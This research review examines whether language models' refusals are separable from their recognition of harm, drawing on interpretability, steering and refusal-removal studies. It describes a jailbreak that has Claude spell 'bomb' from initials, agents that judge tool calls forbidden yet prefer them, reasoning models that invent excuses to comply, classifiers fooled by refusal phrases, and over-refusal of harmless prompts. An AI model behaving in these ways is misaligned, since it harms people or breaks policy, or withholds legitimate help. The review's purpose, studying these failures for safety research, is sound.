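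One prompt asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude would advertise either product alone, but it refused this request because mixing them produces a toxic gas. No word in the prompt is alarming, so Claude had to infer the danger from its knowledge of chemistry.

More generally, the researchers found two groups of connected features:

- Specific harm features respond to particular dangerous subjects, such as backdoors in computer hacking. They are active mostly in ordinary text of the kind used for pretraining.
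- General "harmful request" features respond to many kinds of harm, typically when a user in a conversation asks an assistant for something harmful or inappropriate.

Features for specific kinds of harm activate features for harm in general, which activate features for refusing. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then combined them into a general feature.

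In one jailbreak, researchers had Claude spell out the word "bomb" from the initials of other words and explain how to make one. Claude began to comply, and its general features for harmful requests were only weakly active at first. When the researchers activated a feature for making bombs as Claude finished the word, the general features became active and Claude could refuse at once. Activating features that represent bombs in other contexts never made refusal the most likely reply. So to refuse, Claude had to represent the request as one for making bombs, and knowing that the subject was bombs wasn't enough.

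If the researchers are right about fine-tuning, safety training teaches a model to decline and also gives it a category, "harmful request", that groups poisoning a well with writing a fraudulent letter because an assistant shouldn't help with either. A base model might know that both are harmful without having a single feature that covers them.

If so, deleting a refusal direction might also remove part of the model's general category of harm, since the two are closely connected. The model could still use what it learned in pretraining to explain why poisoning a well is harmful, but be worse at noticing what an unfamiliar request has in common with other harmful ones. Most tests cover familiar harms, so they would not detect the loss.

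However, the evidence about when the general feature formed is weak. Lindsey and colleagues studied the finished model and had no series of checkpoints like OLMo-3's. They infer the feature's history partly from finding very few refusal features when they extracted features using only pretraining text. But such text contains relatively few refusals, so the method might have missed those features even if the base model had them. They call the result only "suggestive of the hypothesis". Their method also gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes.

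The general feature in Claude is also easy to confuse with the moral subspace that OLMo-3 had before post-training, because both are general. The moral subspace separates morally loaded stories from neutral ones, while the feature in Claude concerns what a user is asking an assistant to do. A model could learn the moral subspace from novels and newspapers and still need fine-tuning to learn the feature.

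### How safety training changes what a model refuses

Safety training seems to do more than strengthen an existing tendency to refuse, since that alone should produce similar refusal directions whatever the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with each of three methods: example answers, example answers with written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and ORPO, which teaches a model to prefer good answers to bad ones. In all three models, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those the other methods produced. Training on written reasoning produced the direction that differed most from the others.

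The methods also had very different effects on how often the models refused harmless *XSTest* prompts:

| Harmless prompts refused | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.0% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
| Example answers | 59.6% | 36.0% | 62.4% |
| Example answers with reasoning | 42.8% | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 34.4% | 31.6% | 32.0% |

Gemma 2 trained with reasoning also became much safer, so its low refusal rate on harmless prompts didn't come from answering everything. On one set of harmful prompts, the share that drew an unsafe answer fell from 72.1% in the base model to 7.9%. With training on example answers alone, the share fell only to 31.0%, and the model refused over a third of the harmless prompts. Gemma learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones far better from reasons than from refusals.

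In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal in safety-training data into a stock statement, such as an apology, and a rationale for refusing. In their account, the stock statements made models more likely to rely on superficial cues, and so worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Training on rationales alone reduced false refusals while keeping safety comparable.

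Both studies count refusals, so neither shows whether the models' judgement of harm changed. A model trained on apologies might still recognise that killing a Python process is harmless, but refuse because it learned to associate "kill" with apologising. In that case, safety training would have left the model's recognition of harm unchanged and tied refusal to a cruder cue, such as a single word. Zhao and colleagues found this kind of mismatch between judgement and refusal in Llama 3.

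Nguyen and colleagues also argue that models learn concepts of harm in pretraining, on the grounds that replacing activations in the first layer usually affected refusal. This support is weak because replacing activations that early is close to replacing the words of the request, so an effect there may show only that the model's answer depends on what the user asked.

### Judging harm without having learned to refuse

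A helpful-only model is a better comparison than a base model in one respect, because it answers questions instead of continuing text. The best-known evidence comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022), an Anthropic paper about training a model to be harmless without human labels identifying harmful answers.

The researchers started with a model trained with human feedback to be helpful. They gave it requests likely to produce harmful answers, and it often answered them. They then asked the same model to criticise its answer against a written principle, such as avoiding help with illegal acts, and to rewrite the answer. They trained a model on the rewritten answers only afterwards, so the criticism came from a model that had not yet gone through this harmlessness training.

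This is the kind of free-text explanation missing from research on refusal removal. The critiques seem to have been useful, because answers rewritten after a critique were less harmful than answers rewritten without one. The paper also found that more capable models were significantly better at identifying harm.

The study appeared in December 2022, only weeks after ChatGPT, so the model can't have learned to criticise harmful answers from the ChatGPT transcripts that later spread across the web.

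But the model had a lot of help, because the principle specified what to look for and the prompts included worked examples of criticism. The experiment shows that a helpful model could explain harm when prompted, which is enough to refute the idea that a model must learn to refuse before it can judge harm. It doesn't show that the model would have raised the problem unprompted, and in its first answers, before anyone asked for criticism, it often simply helped. Nor does it show that the model would have judged harm as well as one with safety training.

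Anthropic's current influence-campaign tests, which used helpful-only versions of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, are weaker evidence of judgement. A model that plans such a campaign well presumably represents something about how deception affects people, but the tests score the plan and don't include a question about whether it would be wrong.

Helpful-only models may be somewhat cautious too. Anthropic has described some of them as models from which it removed safeguards and harmlessness training, which leaves open whether they ever had any. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes a system card which says that Anthropic had another model check 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities, including some from a helpful-only version, for refusals and deliberate mistakes. A helpful-only model that refused or made deliberate mistakes would be a poor example of judgement without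 refusal.

Harm classifiers also judge harm without refusing, by reading a request or an answer and returning a label. Their developers train them on labelled examples of harm, so their success is weak evidence of what models learn in pretraining. They can also mistake refusal for harmlessness. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that adding a refusal phrase to the start of a harmful answer could make classifiers label it harmless. One training set for classifiers, WildGuardMix, contains no answer to a harmful prompt that both refuses and is harmful, so a classifier trained on it could learn to treat any answer with an apology as safe.

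Wang and colleagues graded their base model's replies with WildGuard, a classifier from the same project, so they may have undercounted harmful replies in which the model opens with an apology and then helps anyway.

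## Whether recognising harm controls what a model does

A model's internal signal for harm could be readable but lack causal control, the power to change behaviour. Similarly, a car's fuel gauge indicates when the car will stop, but moving the needle by hand won't take the car any further. Researchers can test for causal control in ordinary models that can still refuse.

### Agents that prefer what they judge forbidden

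In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Each scenario gives the model a task, some facts and a set of tools. In one version, the model judges a proposed tool call by answering ALLOW or BLOCK. In the other, it chooses its next tool call from several candidates. The rest of the scenario stays the same, so any gap between verdict and choice comes from the model.

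The main scenarios involve an action that would work but that a stated policy forbids. For example, an agent might be able to send a file even though the people described in it haven't consented. The researchers tested Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Mistral Small 3.2, which have between 24 and 32 billion parameters. In all 60 scenarios of this kind, Gemma correctly judged the action forbidden but still preferred it. Mistral did the same in 35 and Qwen in 16.

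In this study, an action is "safe" if it complies with the scenario's policy. Some policies concern matters such as review and approval, where a breach might harm nobody. The study therefore tests whether models act on their knowledge of a rule, which is only part of recognising harm.

The models also never carried out an action. Chen and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to each candidate tool call and compared the forbidden one with the alternatives. A model running freely might have done something else, such as asking the user for permission.

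### Readable information at the moment of action

One possible explanation is that the model stops tracking the policy when it moves from judging to acting. To check this, Chen and colleagues trained a probe on activations from the judgement version and applied it to activations from the action version without retraining. They removed giveaway words such as ALLOW and BLOCK from the scenarios, and tested the probe on kinds of policy not included in its training data.

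They report the results as AUROC, which here is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen forbidden action as more dangerous than a randomly chosen permitted one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. The best values were 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral, so even Mistral's probe ranked about three pairs in four correctly. The researchers picked the best layer for each model after seeing the results, so these figures somewhat overstate how well the probes rank actions.

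AUROC does not depend on the threshold the probe uses to separate safe from unsafe. In a separate check on Qwen, the probe ranked essentially every pair correctly at one layer, but its yes-or-no answers were no better than guessing because all the scores had shifted to the same side of the threshold. Moving the threshold raised accuracy to 97%. Someone who looked only at the original answers would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

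The models therefore seem to keep at least some of the relevant information when they choose an action, so losing it can't fully explain their choices.

### Pushing the verdict and watching the action

Chen and colleagues then looked for directions that control each output. For each training scenario, they calculated which small change to the activations would move the verdict most quickly from ALLOW towards BLOCK, and averaged these changes into a judgement direction. An action direction came from the same calculation applied to the model's preference for the forbidden tool call. They measured that preference as

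m = ℓ(forbidden call) − log Σ exp ℓ(alternative call),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token and the sum runs over the alternatives. A lower m means a weaker preference for the forbidden action.

They added each direction to the activations at the same strength, in 60 scenarios that had played no part in finding the directions. Positive numbers below are changes towards safety:

| Model | Effect of judgement direction on verdict | Effect of judgement direction on action | Effect of action direction on action | Ratio of the two action effects |
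|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.88 | 0.00199 | 0.09507 | 2.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 42.66 | −0.00165 | 0.04567 | 3.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6.52 | 0.00066 | 0.06405 | 1.0% |

Mistral's shift of 6.52 multiplies the odds of BLOCK over ALLOW by several hundred, yet the same push barely affects which tool call the model prefers. The ratios ignore signs, and Gemma's 3.6%, the largest of the three, is a slight push towards the forbidden action. At other strengths, up to twice this one, the ratio stayed below 11%.

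The action direction also had little effect. In Qwen, it lowered the forbidden call's average probability per token by about 9% relative to the alternatives. The table reports changes in a score, and a change of this size might or might not make the model prefer a different tool call.

The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the researchers built each direction to be the quickest way of changing its own output, so the action direction was bound to do better on actions. The quickest way to make a model say BLOCK may be to influence its choice of word without changing its assessment of the policy. Zhao and colleagues faced the same problem when they steered models towards refusing, and dealt with it by reversing what the words meant.

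A broader test in the same paper makes the separation look less extreme, at least for Mistral. Chen and colleagues took the 16 most important judgement directions instead of just one, and split the action direction into a part that lies within those 16 and a part that lies outside them. When both parts were rescaled to the same strength, the part inside had 47% as much effect on action as the part outside in Mistral, compared with 14% in Gemma and 9% in Qwen. Some of what controls Mistral's verdicts can therefore also control its actions, although the single judgement direction captures little of it.

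Control over action doesn't depend on this shared part, since in Mistral the part of the action direction outside the judgement directions worked about as well as the whole. The two sets of 16 directions overlapped by only 0.9 to 3.3% at the layers where these tests worked, compared with about 0.3% by chance. They overlapped more, by 7.1%, at a later layer of Gemma, but the action direction had almost no effect there, which suggests that the angle between two directions is a poor guide to control.

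Judgement and action aren't independent, however. When the researchers added the action direction while Gemma was giving its verdict, the model became more likely to say ALLOW in all 60 scenarios, even though the same change makes it less inclined to take a forbidden action. In Mistral, the effect on the verdict changed sign from layer to layer. The link between judgement and action therefore isn't a single judgement of safety that feeds both.

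### What a written verdict does

An agent might still use its judgement if it gave a verdict first and acted afterwards. Chen and colleagues tested this by putting both stages in one text. They pushed the activations towards BLOCK just before the verdict, kept the written verdict as BLOCK in every condition, and then asked for the final action. The push strongly affected the verdict score in all three models, but its effect on the later action was not statistically different from that of a random push.

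But when the verdict is fixed, the model's judgement can't affect its action in the most obvious way, which is through the model reading the verdict it has just written. Reading the verdict does seem to affect the action. When the researchers wrote the verdict into the prompt themselves, changing ALLOW to BLOCK lowered the preference for the forbidden action by 0.10 to 0.15, more than the action direction did in the table above.

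Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the activations from just before the verdict with those from a twin scenario in which the policy was the opposite. In Mistral, 10 of 120 swaps changed the verdict, and the action preference shifted by 0.135 to match. In the other 110, the preference did not change. Ten cases are not many, and the verdict changed only once in Qwen and never in Gemma. The swaps were also mild, moving the verdict score by at most 0.41 on average, compared with 4 to 19 for the deliberate push.

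Chen and colleagues conclude that improving a model's recognition of danger or its self-critique may not be enough to make it act safely. This is reasonable for recognition that the model doesn't write down, but less convincing for self-critique, because a model that criticises its plan writes down a verdict, and written verdicts had a large effect in this study. The unwritten verdicts don't support motivational internalism, the view that anyone who makes a moral judgement is at least somewhat motivated to act on it, though a verdict about company policy may not count as a moral judgement.

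### The refusal cliff

Reasoning models have many chances to state a judgement before they answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked what happens to refusal during that reasoning. They trained a probe to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers, then applied it to every token of a model's reasoning about harmful requests. The refusal score is the probability that the probe outputs.

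In models that often comply with harmful requests, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in models that reliably refuse. Then it dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the reasoning, and the model complied. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. It appeared in small models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which were better at refusing, had little or no cliff.

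The researchers traced the drop to certain attention heads, the components that bring information forward from earlier tokens. Most heads had little effect on the score at the cliff, but a few lowered it considerably. The two R1 imitators they studied most closely gave harmful answers to between 19% and 38% of requests, depending on the model and the test. Switching off about 3% of the heads reduced this to below 10%.

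This looks like strong evidence that a model can recognise harm without acting on that recognition. A signal to refuse apparently persists through most of the model's reasoning until a late step overrides it. Switching off the heads responsible for the override restores refusal, so the signal must have been able to influence the answer. It would help to know whether the same change also makes the models refuse harmless requests, because a general increase in refusals would also reduce harmful answers.

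The probe could have learned to detect an intention to refuse, a dangerous subject, or both, because its training examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of ordinary answers came from general conversation. If it detects mainly the subject, the cliff would mean that the model's representation of danger fades just before it answers, which would be evidence against separation. If it detects mainly the intention, the cliff shows that the intention changes shortly before the behaviour does, but not what happens to the recognition of harm. A separate measurement of the harm signal on the closing markers would settle this.

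Zhao and colleagues' results make the second reading more likely. The cliff occurs at markers just before an answer, and the researchers found that activations at such markers in ordinary chat models reflect refusal more than harm.

The reasoning seems to contribute to the drop. When Yin and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short and made it answer immediately, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often.

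### Models that reason themselves into complying

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes what in a model's reasoning might lead it to comply with harmful requests. Yong and Bach studied models that developers had trained further on harmless material, mostly mathematics, science or code, to improve their reasoning. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests before this training and to 60 to 95% after it.

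In about 20 to 60% of those harmful answers, the model made up an excuse for helping. For example, when asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model assumed the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this.

The models seemed to recognise the harm. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning also acknowledged that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked the models directly whether the requests were safe, they answered "unsafe" 95 to 99% of the time. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because every request in the test was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

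So far this resembles the cliff, in that the model recognises harm and helps anyway. But Yong and Bach also measured what happened inside one model, s1.1-7B, as it wrote excuses, using one direction for perceived harmfulness and another for compliance. In 102 cases, they compared the excuse with a replacement sentence, which they got by having the model rewrite the excuse until it no longer contained one. The reasoning before that sentence was the same in both versions.

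After an excuse, perceived harmfulness fell by 2.9 on the researchers' scale and compliance rose by 3.1. After a replacement, the changes were close to zero (0.1 and −0.2). When the researchers added the perceived-harmfulness direction back immediately after an excuse, the model refused more often, and larger additions had a stronger effect. The model's behaviour changed with its judgement, as one would expect if recognising harm controlled what it does.

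The strength of this evidence depends on whether the direction tracks perceived harm. Yong and Bach found it by instructing the original model, before its reasoning training, to label every request harmful or every request harmless, so it may partly track a readiness to say "unsafe". The results also depend on how the direction is calculated. s1.1-7B appeared to perceive harmful requests as safe from the outset when they averaged over the words of the model's answers, but as very unsafe when they averaged over the words of the requests. Perceived harmfulness fell after excuses with both methods, so the fall is more trustworthy than the starting level.

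Different kinds of excuse had different effects:

| Type of excuse | Change in perceived harmfulness | Change in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| The user means well | −4.1 | +2.8 |
| The question is hypothetical | −3.5 | +4.4 |
| Something good may come of it | −3.3 | +3.2 |
| It is for education | −3.1 | +3.5 |
| It is for fiction | −3.0 | +2.9 |
| There may be a legal exception | −1.9 | +2.6 |

If compliance rose only because perceived harm fell, the excuse that lowers perceived harm the most should also raise compliance the most. Assuming that the user means well lowers perceived harm the most, but four other excuses raise compliance more. The margins of error on compliance are nearly one point either way, so the data can't rule out a simple relationship between the two, but they give little evidence for one.

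A model may also make excuses because it is already inclined to comply. After its reasoning training, s1.1-7B leaned strongly towards compliance as soon as it finished reading a harmful request, before it had written anything, whereas the original model leaned strongly towards refusal. The reasoning model could have been inclined to help from the start and produced a justification along the way. The comparison with replacement sentences shows that the excuse adds to this inclination, but not that the excuse creates it. Yong and Bach also trained a version of the model with 50 examples of reasoning about safety. It still made excuses in about 37% of its safe answers, but refused anyway.

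Even if the fall in perceived harm is real, the model's judgement isn't necessarily bad. A request from someone testing a shop's security would be less harmful than the same request from a thief. The model may be correctly judging a situation it has invented. In that case, its judgement would still control its behaviour, and the problem to fix would be its habit of inventing facts about the user.

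The cliff and the excuses may be part of the same process. Yin and colleagues averaged the refusal score over many pieces of reasoning of different lengths, which could hide brief dips after individual excuses. The heads that lower the score at the end bring information forward from earlier in the text, and that information might include the excuses. This would explain why less reasoning meant a smaller cliff. It is only a guess, but researchers could test it by checking whether the cliff also appears after reasoning that contains no excuses.

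### How far the written reasoning decides the answer

The request alone might determine whether a reasoning model complies, in which case the reasoning it writes would have no effect. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this with 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts. For each prompt, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, then five answers following each piece. They scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the reasoning made no difference, answers that followed the same reasoning should vary about as much as answers that followed different reasoning.

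| Model | Average spread of scores for the same prompt | Average spread for the same prompt and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Spread here means standard deviation. Fixing the reasoning roughly halved it in the two DeepSeek models and nearly eliminated it in GPT-OSS.

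These averages can exaggerate the effect of reasoning. Suppose that 24 of the 25 answers to a prompt are refusals and one, by chance, is fully compliant. The spread over all 25 answers is 0.20. Within the five groups, it is 0.40 for the group with the compliant answer and zero for the others, an average of 0.08. The spread would therefore fall by more than half even though the reasoning had no influence. The 93% fall for GPT-OSS is too large to explain this way, but some of the fall in the other models could be an artefact of the averaging.

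The evidence is clearer in individual prompts. For a prompt about how to commit identity theft, the DeepSeek model based on Llama wrote five pieces of reasoning. Three led to refusal every time the researchers sampled an answer, and the other two led to full compliance every time. Each model had a similarly sharp split on at least 32 prompts.

In this model, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined how the model answered. Its answers scored 0.00 on average when the reasoning began with a statement that someone was asking how to commit identity theft, and 0.98 when it began with an attempt to work out how someone might do so. The same openings had similar effects on the DeepSeek model based on Qwen, where the averages were 0.13 and 1.00.

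Both openings name the same crime, so the model probably represents the subject similarly after either. But only one mentions a person making a request. Lindsey and colleagues found general "harmful request" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that also respond mainly to someone making a request. A similar mechanism could explain the difference here, since the model may refuse over identity theft only when it also represents someone as asking for it. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test this.

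GPT-OSS reached its decision more gradually as it reasoned. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek models, which learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning, may have learned to write out deliberation without using it to decide. GPT-OSS was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies, but it is also more than twice the size of the others, so the comparison can't show that training caused the difference.

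The figure of 0.003 for GPT-OSS is partly due to the reasoning often containing the decision. In one published example, the model judges a request for help with a drug laboratory against policy. It identifies the policy the request would breach, calls the request disallowed and writes that it must refuse. After that, the answer is unlikely to vary much. Fixing the reasoning shows that the answer follows the written decision, but reveals little about whether a judgement of harm led to that decision.

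To study how a model's judgements about harm lead to its decisions, researchers change the arguments it is given. In a small experiment with GPT-OSS, Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into the model's reasoning and found that they often reversed its decisions. But a model may simply continue an argument inserted into its reasoning, even if it would have reached a different conclusion by itself.

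The link between GPT-OSS's refusals and harm is only correlational, so it doesn't prove, as Reblitz-Richardson claims, that a model can base its refusals on harm and still be argued out of them. But the model still refused about half of the harmful requests when given an argument for helping, which suggests that something besides the latest argument also influences its decision. Possibilities include recognition of harm and trained habit.

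## What evidence would show that the two are separable

When Reblitz-Richardson removed refusal from Qwen2.5, the model stopped refusing harmful requests but still answered 39 of 48 moral questions correctly, down from 42. Results like this invite the following argument:

1. The intervention removed the model's representation of refusal.
2. The altered model still reasons about harm.
3. An ability that survives the loss of a component does not depend on that component.
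4. So safety behaviour is separable from understanding of harm.

Even if steps 1 to 3 are true, they establish only half of the conclusion, which is that understanding harm doesn't depend on refusal. Refusal might still depend on understanding harm. A smoke detector still detects smoke when its siren is disconnected, but the siren can't respond to smoke without the detector. The conclusion also mentions safety behaviour in general, whereas the experiment concerns only refusal, and a model can be careful in other ways. There are also reasons to doubt each of the three steps.

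### Did the intervention remove refusal?

Llama 3.1 still refused nearly half of harmful requests after the deletion, so premise 1 is false for that model. If part of the refusal mechanism remains, the model's judgement might still rely on it.

Much of the mechanism behind refusals may keep running even after refusals stop completely. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each attention head contributes specifically to the refusal signal. The leading head accounted for 11.7% of the total and the top ten for 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Deleting the refusal direction blocks the channel that all these heads write to, but the heads still work and may influence other parts of the model.

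Backup mechanisms are another possibility. Prakash and colleagues found features that influence refusal only after others stop working, and language models seem to tolerate damage well. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set parts of models' weights to zero and looked for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Damage to a single layer caused symptoms in models with about 1 billion parameters. In a model with 7 billion, the same damage caused no detectable symptoms, and clear symptoms appeared only when they damaged several layers together. Most research on refusal removal uses models at least that large.

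### Did it remove only refusal?

Researchers usually find a refusal direction by comparing harmful requests the model refused with harmless requests it answered. In a toy model with two activations, suppose refusing adds 2 to the first and harm adds 2 to the second. A refused harmful request is then at (2, 2) and an answered harmless one is at (0, 0). The difference is (2, 2), which points halfway between refusal and harm. If the data also included harmful requests the model answered, at (0, 2), subtracting them from the refused harmful ones would give (2, 0), which is refusal alone.

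If an experiment deletes a blend of the model's harm and refusal signals, any decline in its judgement of harm could come from losing part of the harm signal. If its judgement survives, the case for independence seems stronger, because the deletion removed more than it needed to. But the model may also have stopped refusing because the deletion weakened its harm signal. The experiment would then show that the model can still explain harm after partly losing its ability to recognise it, but would provide little evidence about the effect of losing refusal.

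Safety classifiers show that a system can confuse harm with refusal when the two always occur together in its data. In the training data for the classifier WildGuard, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "harmless". To measure the effect, *When Refusal Looks Safe* added a refusal phrase, such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request," to the start of 282 harmful answers from a test set, leaving the harmful content unchanged.

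WildGuard flagged only 67.4% of the harmful answers before any opening was added. At least one of three refusal openings changed its verdict to harmless for 37.7% of all the harmful answers, more than half of those it had flagged. Three openings without a refusal, including a remark that Paris is the capital of France, changed the verdict for only 0.7%.

Adding "I cannot." changed 4.6% of WildGuard's verdicts and "I cannot fulfill your request." changed 21.4%, but "fulfill your request." by itself changed none, so the effect doesn't come from single words. WildGuard seems to have learned to detect refusal fairly well and to use it as evidence of harmlessness.

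Two other classifiers were trained on data with more varied safe answers, including some that explained the harm or offered a different kind of help. Refusal phrases changed 5.6% and 4.9% of their verdicts, close to the 5.3% and 3.6% that control phrases changed. The classifiers also differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the training data caused much of WildGuard's problem.

A direction built only from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones can't separate harm from refusal, because the two always occur together in those examples. WildGuard's training data has the same weakness. Researchers can separate the two by also including harmful requests the model answered and harmless ones it refused, as Zhao and colleagues did.

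### Does the altered model still reason about harm?

Premise 2 can look true because the test is too easy. Suppose an intervention makes a model overlook each mention of a relevant fact one time in ten. If a question depends on a single fact that the text mentions three times, the model misses it about once in a thousand attempts. If a question requires four facts, each mentioned once, the model finds them all only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The damage is the same in both cases, but only the harder question reveals it. Reblitz-Richardson's perfect probe scores have this problem, as does any test made up of obvious harms such as poisoned wells and bank robberies.

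Familiar examples also let a model repeat what it has read. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), describes a patient, WB, who could read 90% of real words aloud but not even the simplest invented ones. A reader can recognize a familiar word as a whole but has to work out an invented one from its letters. Testing WB only on real words would have missed almost the entire impairment.

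In the same way, an altered model might still explain the dangers of a poisoned well after losing the ability to work out the dangers of anything new. Bullinaria's simulations of damaged neural networks make this more plausible. It takes more damage for a network to lose items it learned quickly and thoroughly because they are common or follow a consistent rule, so explanations of common harms should be among the last things an altered model loses.

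Rewording is a partial check for memorisation. OLMo-3's moral direction passed a rewording test, but that test measured what Reblitz-Richardson could detect in the activations of an unaltered model, so a model that no longer refuses could still be giving memorised explanations.

### Does survival show independence?

A model whose judgement of harm survives the deletion of its refusal signal may still have depended partly on that signal. It might normally use the signal when it judges harm and rely on other information when the signal is missing. Premise 3 is therefore true only if "does not depend on" means "can manage without".

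Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, make a similar assumption. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), calls it subtractivity, the idea that damage can remove parts of the mind but can't add new ones. Under this assumption, patients can still find another way to do a task with the parts they have left. Models are easier to interpret in one respect. A model's parameters stay fixed after a deletion unless someone retrains it, so it can't slowly learn a new method. But a backup that already exists can take over immediately.

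Removing refusal can also disrupt an ability that doesn't depend on it. Roll and colleagues note that damaging a model may put it in states unlike any it met in training, so they treat their results as a stress test rather than a guide to what the damaged part normally does. If Llama's judgement gets worse after refusal is removed, the reason may be that its later layers are receiving activations they can't handle.

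This worry is smaller when a deletion changes little. OLMo-3's activations vary less along its refusal direction than along at least 90% of comparable random directions, so the deletion removes very little of their normal variation. The deletion could still shift every activation by a constant amount, which researchers can check for by replacing the deleted part with its average value instead of zero.

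### Single and double dissociation

A single dissociation is a case in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. Refusal removal in Qwen2.5 looks like one.

The standard objection to single dissociations is that the impaired task may just be harder. Davies describes Karl Lashley's experiments, in which rats had trouble with a complex maze if they lost more than 15% of their cortex, whichever part it was. They could lose as much as 50% and still run a simpler maze. This is a dissociation between the two mazes, but it doesn't suggest that rats have a separate brain system for each.

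Refusing a request could require a stronger harm signal than judging it harmful does. Suppose a model has one harm signal with a strength of 10, and the signal must be at least 6 for the model to refuse a request but only 3 for it to call the request harmful. An intervention that lowers the signal to 5 would eliminate refusals and leave verdicts unchanged, even though both depend on the same signal.

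In 1955, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for the reverse case as well. In a double dissociation, one patient fails at task A but can do task B, and another patient, with damage elsewhere, fails at B but can do A. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the best-known example, in which damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech. In the toy model, weakening the single harm signal could not produce a double dissociation, because any reduction that stopped the model from recognising harm would also stop it from refusing.

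Teuber thought that a double dissociation amounted to conclusive proof, but few people would now defend that. Davies treats it as evidence for separate systems only when they are the best explanation available. Critics have found at least three other explanations:

- One system can use its parts unequally. Plaut, in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), trained a network to get from written words to their meanings. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, concrete words had more features of meaning and relied more on one set of connections, while abstract words relied more on another. Damage to one set mainly impaired concrete words, and damage to the other mainly impaired abstract ones, although a single network handled both.
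- Chance can produce the pattern. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, attribute the apparent double dissociations in their network to the tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage a system in enough ways, a few versions will happen to be worse at one task and a few at the other.
- Two tasks can draw differently on one resource. Suppose that model A refuses 90% of harmful requests and judges 80% of cases correctly, while model B manages 40% and 60%. A is better at refusing than judging, and B is the opposite. But A beats B at both tasks, so B may just have more damage to something they share. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact.

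The pattern is more convincing if each model clearly beats the other at one task. Suppose model A refuses 90% of the time and judges correctly 50% of the time, while model B refuses 10% of the time and judges correctly 80% of the time. Different amounts of damage to a shared resource can't explain this result, as long as both abilities decline when the resource does. Plaut's explanation would still be possible. As Chater argues, each double dissociation has to be considered on its merits, alongside other evidence.

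### Refusal that survives the loss of harm judgement

A double dissociation would require two models: one that judges harm well but no longer refuses, and one that can't judge harm but still refuses harmful requests. The second model would decline to help poison a well without being able to tell whether drinking the water would hurt anyone. It would also have to answer harmless requests, because a model can refuse everything without any judgement.

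There is no known demonstration of this reverse case. After Reblitz-Richardson erased OLMo-3's judgement direction, the model refused more often, but its accuracy on moral questions was 74.2% before the erasure and 75.8% after it. The model kept its judgement, so the experiment can't show whether refusal would survive the loss of it.

Before any intervention, OLMo-3 complied with borderline requests 77% of the time when it understood their moral content and 73% of the time when it did not. If understanding led to refusal, we would expect it to lower compliance. But this weak link isn't the reverse case either, because a correlation can be weak for many reasons and OLMo-3 doesn't refuse much in the first place.

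A model's refusal to explain how to kill the lights in a room is evidence that judging harm and refusing are separable only if the model judged the request to be harmless. If it mistook the request for a harmful one, its refusal followed its judgement.

In Zhao and colleagues' results, Llama 3's internal harm signal tended to classify harmless requests correctly even when the model refused them. The model therefore seems able to refuse without a strong harm signal, which is evidence that alarming words can trigger refusal by another route. But these refusals come from a model that can still recognise harm, so they don't show that it would go on refusing harmful requests if it lost that ability.

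### Four accounts and what they predict

At least four accounts of how refusal and harm judgement relate remain possible. The two could be independent systems, in which case refusal would need its own harm detector. A single harm signal could feed both judgement and refusal. Refusal could depend on broad moral content, including unfairness and dishonesty as well as harm. Or refusal could be a learned response to certain words and phrasings.

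| Intervention | Independent systems | One harm signal, two outputs | Broad moral content | Surface pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove refusal | Judgement survives | Judgement survives | Judgement gets worse | Judgement survives |
| Remove the harm recognition used for judging | Refusal survives, even for disguised requests | Refusal fails too | Refusal weakens, but other moral content still triggers some | Refusal survives for requests with alarming words |
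| Steer the harm signal | Only verdicts change | Verdicts and refusals change | Both change, and steering other moral signals also affects refusals | Only verdicts change |
| Steer the refusal signal | Only refusals change | Only refusals change | Both may change | Only refusals change |
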